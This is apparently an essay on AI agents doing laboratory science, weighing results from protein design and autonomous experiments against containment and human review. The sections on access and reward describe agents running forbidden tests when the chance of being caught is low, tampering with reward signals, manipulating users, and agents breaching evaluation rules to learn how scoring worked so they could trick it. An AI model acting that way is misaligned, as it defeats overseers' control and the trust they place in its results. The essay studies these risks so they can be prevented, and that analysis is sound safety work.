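Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of Claude's 1,320 protein designs (27%) bound their targets, with at least one success against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%. When the models worked on all their targets at once, the rate was 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, its rate was 35.1%.

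To work out the shapes, Claude relied on specialised programs that protein designers already use, and it followed a set of expert instructions, as Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. The instructions run to about 16,000 words, a third of them on the science and the rest on matters such as managing time, computing power and other agents, according to Shanehsazzadeh (2026) in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. Claude still made many decisions that a specialist would normally make, including which part of each target to aim for and which designs to submit.

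Claude finished all its designs before anyone tested them and never used the results to improve them, so this was not a closed loop. Its success therefore supports the view that a system can achieve a lot by computing with existing data, although Claude, like AlphaFold, relied on earlier laboratory measurements of proteins.

However, the computing could not show which designs would work. Claude ranked 30 designs for each target in each attempt, and only 49% of its first choices bound, so a reliable test of a first choice yielded almost a full bit of information. None of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein was a confirmed success. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, but the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

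Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, did not know which Claude model had designed each protein. Laboratory tests can be inconclusive. A sixteenth target clumped together and stuck to the instruments, so the companies could not tell whether any of the 120 designs for it worked. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (October 2026) described another project in which the same two companies tested 211 designs. Even a confirmed binder is only an early step towards a drug, because researchers still have to find out what it does in the body.

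### Agents that chose their own question

In all these cases, people defined what the system was looking for and most of what it could vary. Adam matched genes to enzymes, GPT-5 adjusted a list of ingredients, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose the target proteins. The results are good evidence that experiments are useful, but weaker evidence that an AI system can decide what is worth discovering.

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave their agents more freedom. The experiments use a diamond with many defects, each of which is a nitrogen atom next to a gap in the crystal and behaves like a small magnet. Microwave pulses can turn these magnets, and their brightness under a laser shows which way they point. Each defect responds slightly differently, so the brightness of the whole group after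 a series of pulses is hard to predict.

The researchers described the equipment and asked for a question about information science in which physics was essential. Several agents made proposals. Another agent, using GPT-6, acted as the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) and rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours. Many repeated the same few ideas until a manager agent noticed and told the others to avoid those ideas.

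They settled on asking how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the brightness after any series of up to L pulses. The pulses have the same strength and length but can differ in phase, the point in the microwave's cycle at which they start. The principal investigator proved that the answer is L² + 1, so ten measurements are enough for three pulses, while the original proposal had only shown that 91 would be enough. The proof needed no laboratory, but it assumes that each defect responds in the same way throughout a series. Only measurements could show whether that was close enough to true in a real diamond.

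The first planned experiment was a poor test of the law, because an ordinary method of filling in missing values would have made the same predictions. The agent in charge rejected it. In the new plan, the law predicted a clear difference between certain measurements, whereas the ordinary method predicted none. The agents decided in advance how they would judge the result.

The first full run met all ten criteria for accuracy but failed two other checks. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount changed the measurements, when it should have made no difference. An agent using Claude Fable 5 found that the signal had risen by 7.6% during the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the lights. The principal investigator declared the run inconclusive. After the agents changed the order of the measurements, a six-hour run passed every check. The measured difference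 was 40.0 units, compared with the law's prediction of 39.7, give or take 1.3.

The agents deserve credit for rejecting a result that seemed to prove them right, though they had helped cause the problem. The original plan was to measure in short, random cycles, which would have spread the drift more evenly, but two agents agreed to alternate between ten-minute blocks instead.

This is the strongest of these cases for independent discovery, because the agents chose the question, proved a theorem and tested it. But people had chosen the field, built the equipment, written instructions for each agent and set limits on voltage and power. The experiment tested the law on only four series of pulses in one diamond.

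### Building and repairing the laboratory

Equipment limits what a system can discover. A laboratory that can only mix liquids and measure light will miss any effect that needs a magnet or a furnace. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to add whatever is missing. A researcher gives it a goal, along with photographs and details of the laboratory. The system, which uses GPT-6 Astra, builds a simulated copy of the room and practises the procedure there. With the researcher's approval, it then tries the procedure on real robots and uses cameras and force sensors to correct its movements. It saves successful procedures as ordinary programs, because reasoning through each movement again each time would be too slow.

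In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. After a person approved the plan, it programmed one robot to mix the ingredients in 96 wells on a plate, and used a robotic arm to seal the plate and carry it to a measuring instrument. The most alkaline mixtures glowed brightest. The chemistry was modest, since the system tested combinations of known ingredients, but it had to write some of the equipment's missing controls. In another test, it designed a holder for sample vials, made it on a 3D printer and had a robot install it. More ambitious plans, such as robots carrying samples between floors, have so far worked only in simulation.

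People still had to step in when the sensors were not good enough. Some machines failed without reporting an error, so the system could not tell whether a step had worked. In one laboratory, the cameras could not show how far to lower a needle into a vial, so an operator had to help. The agents also made assumptions they should have checked with someone, and sometimes kept disagreeing with one another until a person decided. Bai and colleagues want the system to show researchers its assumptions and any conflicting evidence when it needs a decision, because the agents work too quickly for people to inspect everything they do.

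## Whether a need for experiments gives AI systems reasons to seek access and control

The researchers on the Ginkgo project welcomed GPT-5's suggestion of extra ingredients because they wanted cheaper protein. An agent with a goal of its own might seek ingredients, instruments or data even if no one wanted it to have them, because knowing more would help it reach the goal. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives a fairly exact account of when this is true.

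### Good's theorem

A decision-maker who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in answer to a puzzle published by the philosopher A. J. Ayer in 1957. A gambler can estimate a horse's chance of winning from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Ayer asked why the gambler should prefer the second estimate, since each may be correct for the evidence behind it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains Good's answer step by step. Frank Ramsey had sketched the same result in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931.

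Suppose an agent must choose between options A and B. The right option is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be right. Guessing has an expected value of 50. A test identifies the right option 90% of the time, so following it has an expected value of 90, and the agent would give up as much as 40 to run the test.

The proof compares choosing after the test with choosing before it. In each bracket below, the first figure is for option A and the second for option B:

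after the test: 0.5 × max(90, 10) + 0.5 × max(10, 90) = 90

before the test: max(0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90) = 50

An agent that waits for an experiment's result before choosing can pick the best option for that result, instead of one option for every possible result. Waiting can't be worse, because the agent could always ignore the result. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) includes a proof of this for agents that make decisions over time.

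The argument is the same whether the payoff of 100 counts cured patients, dollars or paperclips, so an agent with almost any goal has some reason to seek microscopes, passwords, data or permission to run tests. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about buyers of information, who will want to inspect more and more of it if inspection costs nothing. The reason to seek access also gets stronger as an agent has more decisions to make, which is the subject of *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026).

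But it may be a weak reason. In the example, a perfect test would be worth only 50, so no information could be worth more than that to the agent. Further tests also add less. A second independent test of the same quality is worth nothing, because if it agrees with the first, the agent's choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, the agent is back to guessing. With three tests the agent could follow the majority and expect 97.2, so the two extra tests together are worth 7.2. An agent with a modest task may therefore have little to gain from taking over a laboratory, but if the prize were 100 million, the first test would be worth 40 million.

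### When an agent would rather not look

Real tests take time and money, and the agent in the example would turn down a test that cost 45. It would also turn down a cheap test that could not change its choice. If it already gave option A a 95% chance of being right, a result pointing to B would lower that only to 68%. It would choose A whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that this holds whenever every possible result leads to the same decision.

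The test would still have an information gain of about 0.12 bits, so an agent designed to seek information for its own sake might run it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes such an agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, even when exploring distracts it from earning reward. Designers who want an agent to stop gathering information once it knows enough for its task would do better to use the value of information than information gain.

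Penalties can also outweigh the benefit. Suppose the operators forbid the test, and if they catch the agent running it, which happens with probability q, they shut it down and leave it with nothing. The forbidden test is then worth 90 × (1 − q), which is more than the 50 from guessing unless q is above 44%. If the agent could apply for permission, it would be tempted less often, but after a refusal it would face the same calculation.

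Good's theorem also assumes that the test does not change the thing it measures. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which ruins the match. A laboratory can similarly destroy its only sample of a rare material by testing it. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to interpret the result correctly and act on it sensibly.

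Other people's reactions can also make information harmful to whoever has it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee doesn't hold in strategic games, where an agent's choices can change the probabilities it faces. For example, suppose two drivers race towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. If everyone knows that one driver is wearing a blindfold, the other has to swerve, so the blindfold is an advantage. Similarly, an AI system might do better without a company's secrets if having them would make people trust it less.

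The theorem also depends on the agent's theory of choice. Skyrms shows that it fails for evidential decision theory, under which an agent prefers the act that would be the best news about the world. In one example, a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave behind a visible thousand. An evidential agent leaves the thousand, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. It would refuse a free look inside the box, because after looking it would take both the box and the thousand whatever it saw, and expecting to take both is evidence that the box is empty.

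### Information and control

Wanting to know something differs from wanting to change it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to keep the two apart. These diagrams show an agent's decision, its payoff and the other variables that matter, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow into the decision means that the agent knows that variable when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues define three properties a variable can have:

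- Value of information: the agent could do better by knowing the variable before it chooses.
- Value of control: the agent could do better if it could set the variable.
- An instrumental control incentive: the agent can use its decision to influence the variable, and its payoff depends on doing so.

An instrumental control incentive requires a path of arrows in a causal diagram from the decision through the variable to the payoff. A farmer deciding when to harvest would benefit from knowing whether it will rain, and might benefit even more from stopping the rain, but has no instrumental control incentive over the weather because none of the farmer's decisions affect it.

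Everitt and colleagues apply this to a program that recommends posts and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its posts can change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

The program may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions, for instance by stirring up strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. The designers could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Choosing posts the user likes would still increase its reward, but changing the user's opinions would not. This works only if the separate model does not include the effects of earlier posts.

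A laboratory agent that earned reward from a measured glow would have a similar diagram:

recipe → protein → instrument reading → reward

People want the agent to control the amount of protein and to affect the reading only by making more of it, but an agent that could adjust the instrument might raise the reading directly. If it could also email the people who approve purchases, it would have a path to better tests and more reward by influencing their decisions. Taking away its email would remove that path, although the agent would still benefit if they approved more purchases. Consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues propose for predictors, aims to keep such paths out of the training process.

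The diagrams show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are. To draw them, designers have to know what affects what, and the analysis can't account for any path they leave out. It covers a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole plan.

### Whose goal the information serves

Everitt and colleagues point out that influence diagrams were originally a tool for helping people make better decisions. The utility in a diagram can be the operators' rather than the AI system's. GPT-5's list of ingredients made sense as advice to researchers who wanted cheaper protein, and we cannot tell from the list alone whether the model had any goal that the ingredients would serve.

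A refusal by the researchers would have revealed more. A predictor that only estimated which ingredients would help would have had no reason to do anything else, but an agent whose reward depended on getting them would have had a reason to exaggerate their promise or find another supplier. Good behaviour after a refusal is weaker evidence, because an agent that expected people to be watching might also accept the refusal.

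Good's theorem also applies to operators. A drug company that could save a year by letting an AI system run its laboratory has a reason to do so, even if the system has no goals. Its competitors have the same reason. AI systems could gain wide access to laboratories without seeking it, and that access might remain when a company replaces a harmless system with one that has goals.

### From a test of the reward to tampering

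An agent can also experiment on its own reward. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably do so, and that the result could be disastrous. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The number is always accurate, so the operators have not chosen a bad measure.

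Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent therefore has two theories, that its reward follows the task of improving the world or that it follows the signal from the camera. More data of the same kind would fit both equally well, just as the temperature and altitude readings fitted two causal explanations. The agent has to intervene to find out which theory is right.

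The agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, so the agent would reject the first theory. From then on, its best plan would be to control what the camera records.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose running the test means giving up 0.6 in reward, about one step's worth, and control of the camera would raise every later reward from 0.6 to 1. An agent that plans over the next 1,000 rewards could gain 400, so it should run the test if it gives the signal theory more than a 0.15% chance. An agent that plans over only the next five could gain 2, so it should run the test only if the chance is above 30%.

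In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent might then keep trying to make it more certain that the camera would see a 1 forever. People might switch the agent off or an asteroid might hit the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce such risks a little further. An agent powerful enough to win the competition for energy would leave none for people to live on.

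### Assumptions and objections

The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking the task theory far more likely than the signal theory.
4. Testing the theories costs little.
5. It has a wide enough range of actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
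6. It can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible.

Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. The third is false for a chess program. The theory that winning brings reward is much simpler than one involving a computer on Earth whose output someone could alter, and it is hard to see how moving pawns could test which is right. The fourth fails for an agent that plans only for the near future, because a test would use up too much of that time. Cohen thinks an agent that plans only for the next hour would probably be safe, but warns that it might find a way to stop the clock that ends the hour.

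Another objection is that agents need not care about reward at all. The hosts of Hear This Idea put this to Cohen, citing an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. Reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, much as a breeder picks the best dogs from a litter, and the dogs don't have to know what the breeder is looking for. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games cannot succeed by habit alone. It has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This reply is good for agents that must work out new goals from feedback, but weaker for an agent that has learned one fixed skill. Cohen agrees that such an agent might never consider the signal theory.

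Evolution seems to be a counterexample, since it selected people for having descendants, yet most people do not make that their overriding aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what really happens. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training program could simulate a world with sperm banks and adjust an agent to it immediately. Evolution still shows that a selection process can produce capable minds with goals other than what it selected for, so the argument depends on how thorough future training is.

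One proposed remedy is to show the agent some tampered rewards during training and press a button to mark them as invalid. But the agent could still believe a slightly modified signal theory, that reward follows the camera as long as nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks it might be possible to make the signal theory so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and would like someone to study this.

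Other researchers try to remove the incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines agents that might rewrite the program calculating their reward. In one solution, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. If that function rewards clean floors, the agent gives a low score to any plan that just replaces the function with one that always returns the maximum reward, because the floors would stay dirty.

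An agent may also try to influence how a system learns what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions a program that asks a user for a password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, which gives the program a reason to tell the user the password. An agent cannot manipulate the learning process if nothing it does can influence what the system learns about the right goal, but this condition is hard to meet when the system learns from conversations with people. *Reward Function Design* is more optimistic. It suggests that human social instincts show that some reward functions do not produce ruthless power-seekers, though it does not claim to know exactly how to copy those instincts.

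There is now some evidence from real systems. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that when agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in a serious breach of the evaluation's rules, their most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This fits the link Cohen draws between seeking information and tampering, but it does not show that the agents would seek lasting control of a reward.

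### Curiosity and irreversible mistakes

An agent with no wish to tamper can also cause harm by experimenting. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

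An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any world a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Earlier mistakes don't count against it. But an agent that meets the strong form of this definition can never permanently give up on an action it still has chances to try. Suppose it tried something 1,000 times, got nothing and stopped. It could be in a world where the 1,001st attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. Nothing it has seen rules that out, so it has to keep trying.

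If one of those actions has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each attempt carries a 0.1% risk (ε) of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. The event could be the agent's destruction or the release of a deadly virus. They call an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its freedom to reach that state.

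The proof assumes that the agent's true world does not offer almost perfect rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. It also puts no time limit on disaster, which might not happen within the lifetime of any real laboratory. In practice, developers should not ask for an asymptotically optimal agent, meaning one that is sure to find the best strategy everywhere. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough up. He later described himself as not asymptotically optimal because he never tried it and so never found out.

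An agent that weighs the value of information against the risk can make the same choice. In another example from the paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, but there is a 50% chance that it never will. Trying the second button at the start and returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is less than 1%, and another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent may then stop trying that button for good, even though it might have started giving rewards later.

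Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. In a simple simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This approach is safe only if the mentor avoids dangerous experiments. Even with a careful mentor, Mentee would still have a reason to tamper with the reward, because it maximises reward when it acts for itself.

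Other designs let an agent explore only where it can probably get back to its starting point, or make it ask for help when it expects a low reward. Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which considers many plausible theories of the world and judges each plan by the theory that predicts the worst outcome. For an action nobody has tried, at least one theory will usually predict disaster, so the agent avoids it. This protects people from dangerous new actions but also rules out many experiments that could teach them something new.

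## What containment costs a system that needs outside data

People can limit what an AI system can reach, send out or receive, rather than relying only on its own caution. Researchers call this containment. In the strictest form, the system runs on a computer with no network connection, and its operators decide what data go in and who reads the answers.

A sealed system can't collect new data. It can compare the two theories about the antibiotic described earlier, but it can't learn whether treated cells burst unless someone checks. It may get the answer by asking a technician to look, but every experiment it requests is an output that can affect the world. In this case, the request causes a person to do something in a laboratory.

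A request can do harm even if the laboratory refuses it, because someone could read a dangerous protocol in it and use it elsewhere. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes equipment safety from biosecurity, which includes the misuse of biological information. A safety switch on a robot can't prevent that misuse, so operators have to control who sees a system's proposals as well as what its robots do.

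### Earlier work on isolated systems

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed ways to control an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One is that restrictions that make such a system safer also tend to make it less useful.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) classifies safeguards by how much they burden developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder, and heavy containment severely hinders development or limits what the system is good for. One heavy safeguard lets the system answer only a few multiple-choice questions, so that it can't talk its operators into anything. Babcock and colleagues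 think this would work but would "severely hamper" the system's usefulness.

The cost is especially high for a system that designs experiments. Suppose a design for one laboratory plate covers 78 mixtures, each with ten ingredients, and there are eight possible amounts of each ingredient. Choosing among eight amounts takes 3 bits, so the whole plate takes

78 × 10 × 3 = 2,340 bits

A system that could only answer yes or no would have to give 2,340 answers to describe a design of its own. If people wrote 1,024 designs in advance, the system could pick one with ten answers, but it could never suggest an ingredient they hadn't thought of.

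In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy write that heavy containment would make a developer fall behind its competitors. They think responsible researchers might accept safeguards that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. That may be optimistic, since a company whose costs only tripled could also fall behind.

They also discuss withholding information, such as books on psychology, that would help a system manipulate people. But a system needs to know a lot about people to learn what they value, and that knowledge could also help it manipulate them. They regard containment as a way to test systems safely while researchers develop better protections, not as a long-term solution. This earlier work is about containing a superintelligence once it exists, whereas Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on how they train their predictor.

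### Five levels of access

Operators can choose from several arrangements between a sealed computer and an open one.

| Access | What the system can learn | What it can affect | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | What the record implies | People who read or use its answers | When they choose the data and use an answer |
| Simulator | What the record and the simulator's rules imply | The simulated world, and people who use its answers | When they build the simulator and use an answer |
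| Proposals that people select and carry out | Results of the observations and interventions they agree to make | The experiments they run, and anyone who reads a proposal | Before each experiment |
| Remote laboratory with a fixed menu | Results of any observation or intervention on the menu | Samples and instruments, within set limits | When they write the menu, approve a project or stop it |
| Open networks and instruments | Results of any observation or intervention it can arrange | Potentially anything it can connect to or anyone it can contact | Only where someone has added a check |

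A fixed dataset is enough for proofs and for reanalyses such as that of the hormone studies. Operators can also let a system read new material without letting it experiment. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose network connection is off by default. In its autonomous mode, the agent can go online only during certain phases, to read catalogues and scientific literature, and it can't publish anything. This lets it learn from other people's latest experiments, but not from experiments nobody has run.

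When people run the experiments, as they would for Scientist AI, the system can learn about new interventions without controlling any equipment. The main drawbacks are that people take time and reject some good ideas. In the Ginkgo project, for instance, some of the best recipes came from designs that had scored poorly before they were tested.

A fixed menu saves much of that time. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a laboratory that pumps chemicals through small reactors. The laboratory's software runs one project at a time, rejects conditions the equipment can't handle, and starts no chemistry until a technician confirms that the vials are in the right places. Within these limits, the agent raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days.

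In another laboratory, the same agent had a menu of ingredients for mixing liquids. It was trying to make droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees, within one degree, but got no closer than 67.8. It correctly concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing them. The menu limited what the agent could achieve, but it could still tell the researchers what was missing and leave the decision to them.

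People who approve a menu of experiments may not see each one before it happens. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt et al., 2026), an agent chose which chemical samples to measure within limits a researcher had approved. It submitted 13 samples during one stretch of nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. The researcher also raised the maximum number of measurements from 20 to 30 about 20 minutes after approving the project. The software had no way to amend an approved project, so the change went straight into the project's records, outside the approval procedure. The change was harmless, but it shows that a menu restricts a system only as long as people keep to it.

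Some software lets operators switch between levels of containment. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a "safe mode" in which an agent can read instruments and databases but can't change settings, so it can make new observations without intervening. In "dangerous mode", the software automatically approves every request for consent. The developers intend that mode for simulations and for equipment under well-understood conditions.

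With open access, an agent could order a missing ingredient or look for a laboratory with a better instrument. It might get much of this benefit even with some checks in place. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a planned network called InternLab, which would let projects move between laboratories and institutions but check authorisation before each physical action. As more laboratories joined, an agent's reach would come closer to open access, and its safety would depend more on those checks.

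### What a simulator can supply

Experiments in a simulator can produce new and useful results. In 1993 the physicist Cristopher Moore used a computer to find that three equal masses can follow one another around a figure-eight path. Newton's laws imply this orbit, but nobody had noticed it in the three centuries since their publication.

A simulator can't reveal a law its builders left out. If they programmed the solar system using only Newton's laws, Mercury's orbit would come out slightly wrong, and rerunning the program wouldn't reveal the error. Someone would have to compare the simulation with the real planet. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), researchers put twelve language models in simulated worlds with altered physical laws and gave them no hint of the changes. Only one model made any discoveries. Its discoveries were new only to the model,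 because the researchers had written the altered laws.

A few measurements from outside a simulator can show that the simulator is missing something, if the system interprets them well. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gave AI models a simulator of heat flowing through a plate, data from one heating experiment and permission to run four more. The models had to estimate properties such as how well the plate conducts heat, and give a range for each that they were 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator lacked a real effect, such as the resistance of a glued joint inside the plate. In one example, the simulator's best fit to the data looked nearly perfect, but the conductivity estimate was 12% too low.

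When the simulator lacked a real effect, seven of the nine models gave ranges for the plate's properties that contained the true value only 20 to 62% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained it 94% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2's 99%. These two models designed experiments in which the missing effect hardly mattered, for example by heating the plate gently. Some of the models that got the properties wrong still gave ranges that contained the result of a stronger, longer heating experiment, so checking those predictions would not have revealed that the simulator was wrong. The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so the test covers only missing effects that the researchers had thought of.

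Training in a simulator sometimes carries over well to real equipment. *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) taught a robot to take over a retractor, a tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The training used 1,500 simulated demonstrations and no real ones of this task, though it started from a general robot model that other researchers had trained. The robot grasped the tool in 94% of simulated trials and in 90% of 50 real trials on a model abdomen.

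The successful version hid everything in the camera image except the retractor. Without this mask, the robot still succeeded in 88% of simulated trials but in only 22% of real ones. Simulated results also didn't reliably show which design would work better on the real robot. A version trained without examples of recovering from mistakes did worse than the unmasked version in simulation, at 80%, but far better on the real robot, at 78%.

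A simulator can also have the right physical laws but the wrong values for quantities such as weight. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every robot-control model succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The models had trouble with the real bin largely because it was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily. The researchers could weigh the bin and correct the simulator, but they needed real trials to learn that the weight mattered.

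The need for realism also conflicts with one kind of containment. Babcock and colleagues suggest letting a system interact only with a virtual world with as few clues as possible about the outside. This might work for a system that plays games, but not for one that needs realistic simulated patients.

### Whether strict isolation can last

Developers whose systems need outside data have a strong reason to abandon strict isolation, especially if their competitors have already connected their systems to laboratories. On this view, isolation will not last because it puts developers at too great a disadvantage.

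Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, sees this need for outside data as a way to keep control of AI systems. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) distinguishes what a system can read with its existing access from what it can learn only by experimenting or gaining new permissions. Experiments take time no matter how intelligent the system is, and people can require authorisation for experiments and new permissions.

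Luuk tested the argument in a simulation where systems make discoveries by testing ideas. More intelligent systems choose better ideas, but each test takes the same time for every system. With slow physical tests, even a system that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when tests were fast and digital. In the digital case, a superintelligent system finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required slow authorisation, this advantage fell to 2.8 times.

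Waiting for approvals can shrink a strong system's speed advantage over a weak one. Suppose the strong system needs ten one-hour tests to solve a problem and the weak one needs 90, so the strong system is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 30 hours for approvals, they take 40 and 120 hours, and the strong system is only three times as fast.

But the same example shows why companies would want to remove the approvals. Waiting takes up a quarter of the weak system's time and three-quarters of the strong system's, so removing approvals saves a larger share of the time as systems improve. A competitor running the strong system without approvals could finish in 10 hours instead of 40. Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure works against such checks, and the simulation leaves out competition between developers.

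The pressure is much weaker when experiments are slow, because approvals take up little of the total time. For software, where tests may take seconds, Luuk wants operators to "put physics in the loop" by requiring a physical key or several people's authorisation for critical actions. Because this would deliberately add delay, companies are more likely to accept it for a few dangerous actions than for every test.

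Withholding data also gives people less control over a system that needs little of it. Luuk cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that even a correct theory needs confirmation, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. This only partly answers Bostrom, because a system could act on a theory it considered 90% likely without waiting for confirmation. Luuk's second, stronger reply is that even a system with the right answer needs some way to act on it, which people can also restrict.

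A refusal also matters less if the system's developers can go to another laboratory. Many laboratories can mix chemicals, but few have a large particle accelerator. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI may make it easy to produce new ideas but not trustworthy knowledge, and that access controls, release reviews and queues for equipment at national laboratories help protect safety and security. If AI systems produce far more ideas than these laboratories can test, the people who run the laboratories will have more say over which ideas are tested.

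Strict isolation is therefore unlikely to last for systems that people want to use for experimental science, but developers can give it up without allowing open access. Letting a system propose experiments or choose them from a fixed menu provides much of the benefit. The case for relying on these methods is much weaker in software research, where a system can get its data from the computer it runs on.

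Granting access can also be hard to undo. Operators can disconnect a laboratory or restore an earlier version of the system, but other systems can still learn from any results the operators have published.

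## How people can review experiments that AI systems propose

When an AI system only proposes experiments, or picks them from a menu, people still have to decide which to allow. How much work that takes depends on what they review. In the six-month project where GPT-5 designed recipes for making protein, robots tested 36,000 mixtures. If one scientist had spent five minutes checking each mixture, the review would have taken 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work.

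GPT-5 worked in six main rounds, so the scientist could instead have approved a plan for each round in six meetings. With two-hour meetings, the scientist would have had less than two seconds to review each mixture. They would have seen the aim of each round and the list of ingredients, but hardly any of the recipes.

### Steps, plans and limits

Reviewing every step makes sense when there are few steps and a mistake could be serious, as when doctors give the first doses of a new drug. A reviewer who looks closely at one mixture in a series of experiments can notice that a volume is a thousand times too small, but may not notice what the series as a whole could lead to.

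Reviewers who look at the whole plan can ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. They can also check a random sample of the details to estimate how often the system makes mistakes. Checking 300 of the 36,000 mixtures would take 25 hours. If 1% of the mixtures were faulty, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty mixture. But if only one mixture were dangerous, the sample would have less than a 1% chance of including it, so sampling is a poor way to prevent a rare disaster.

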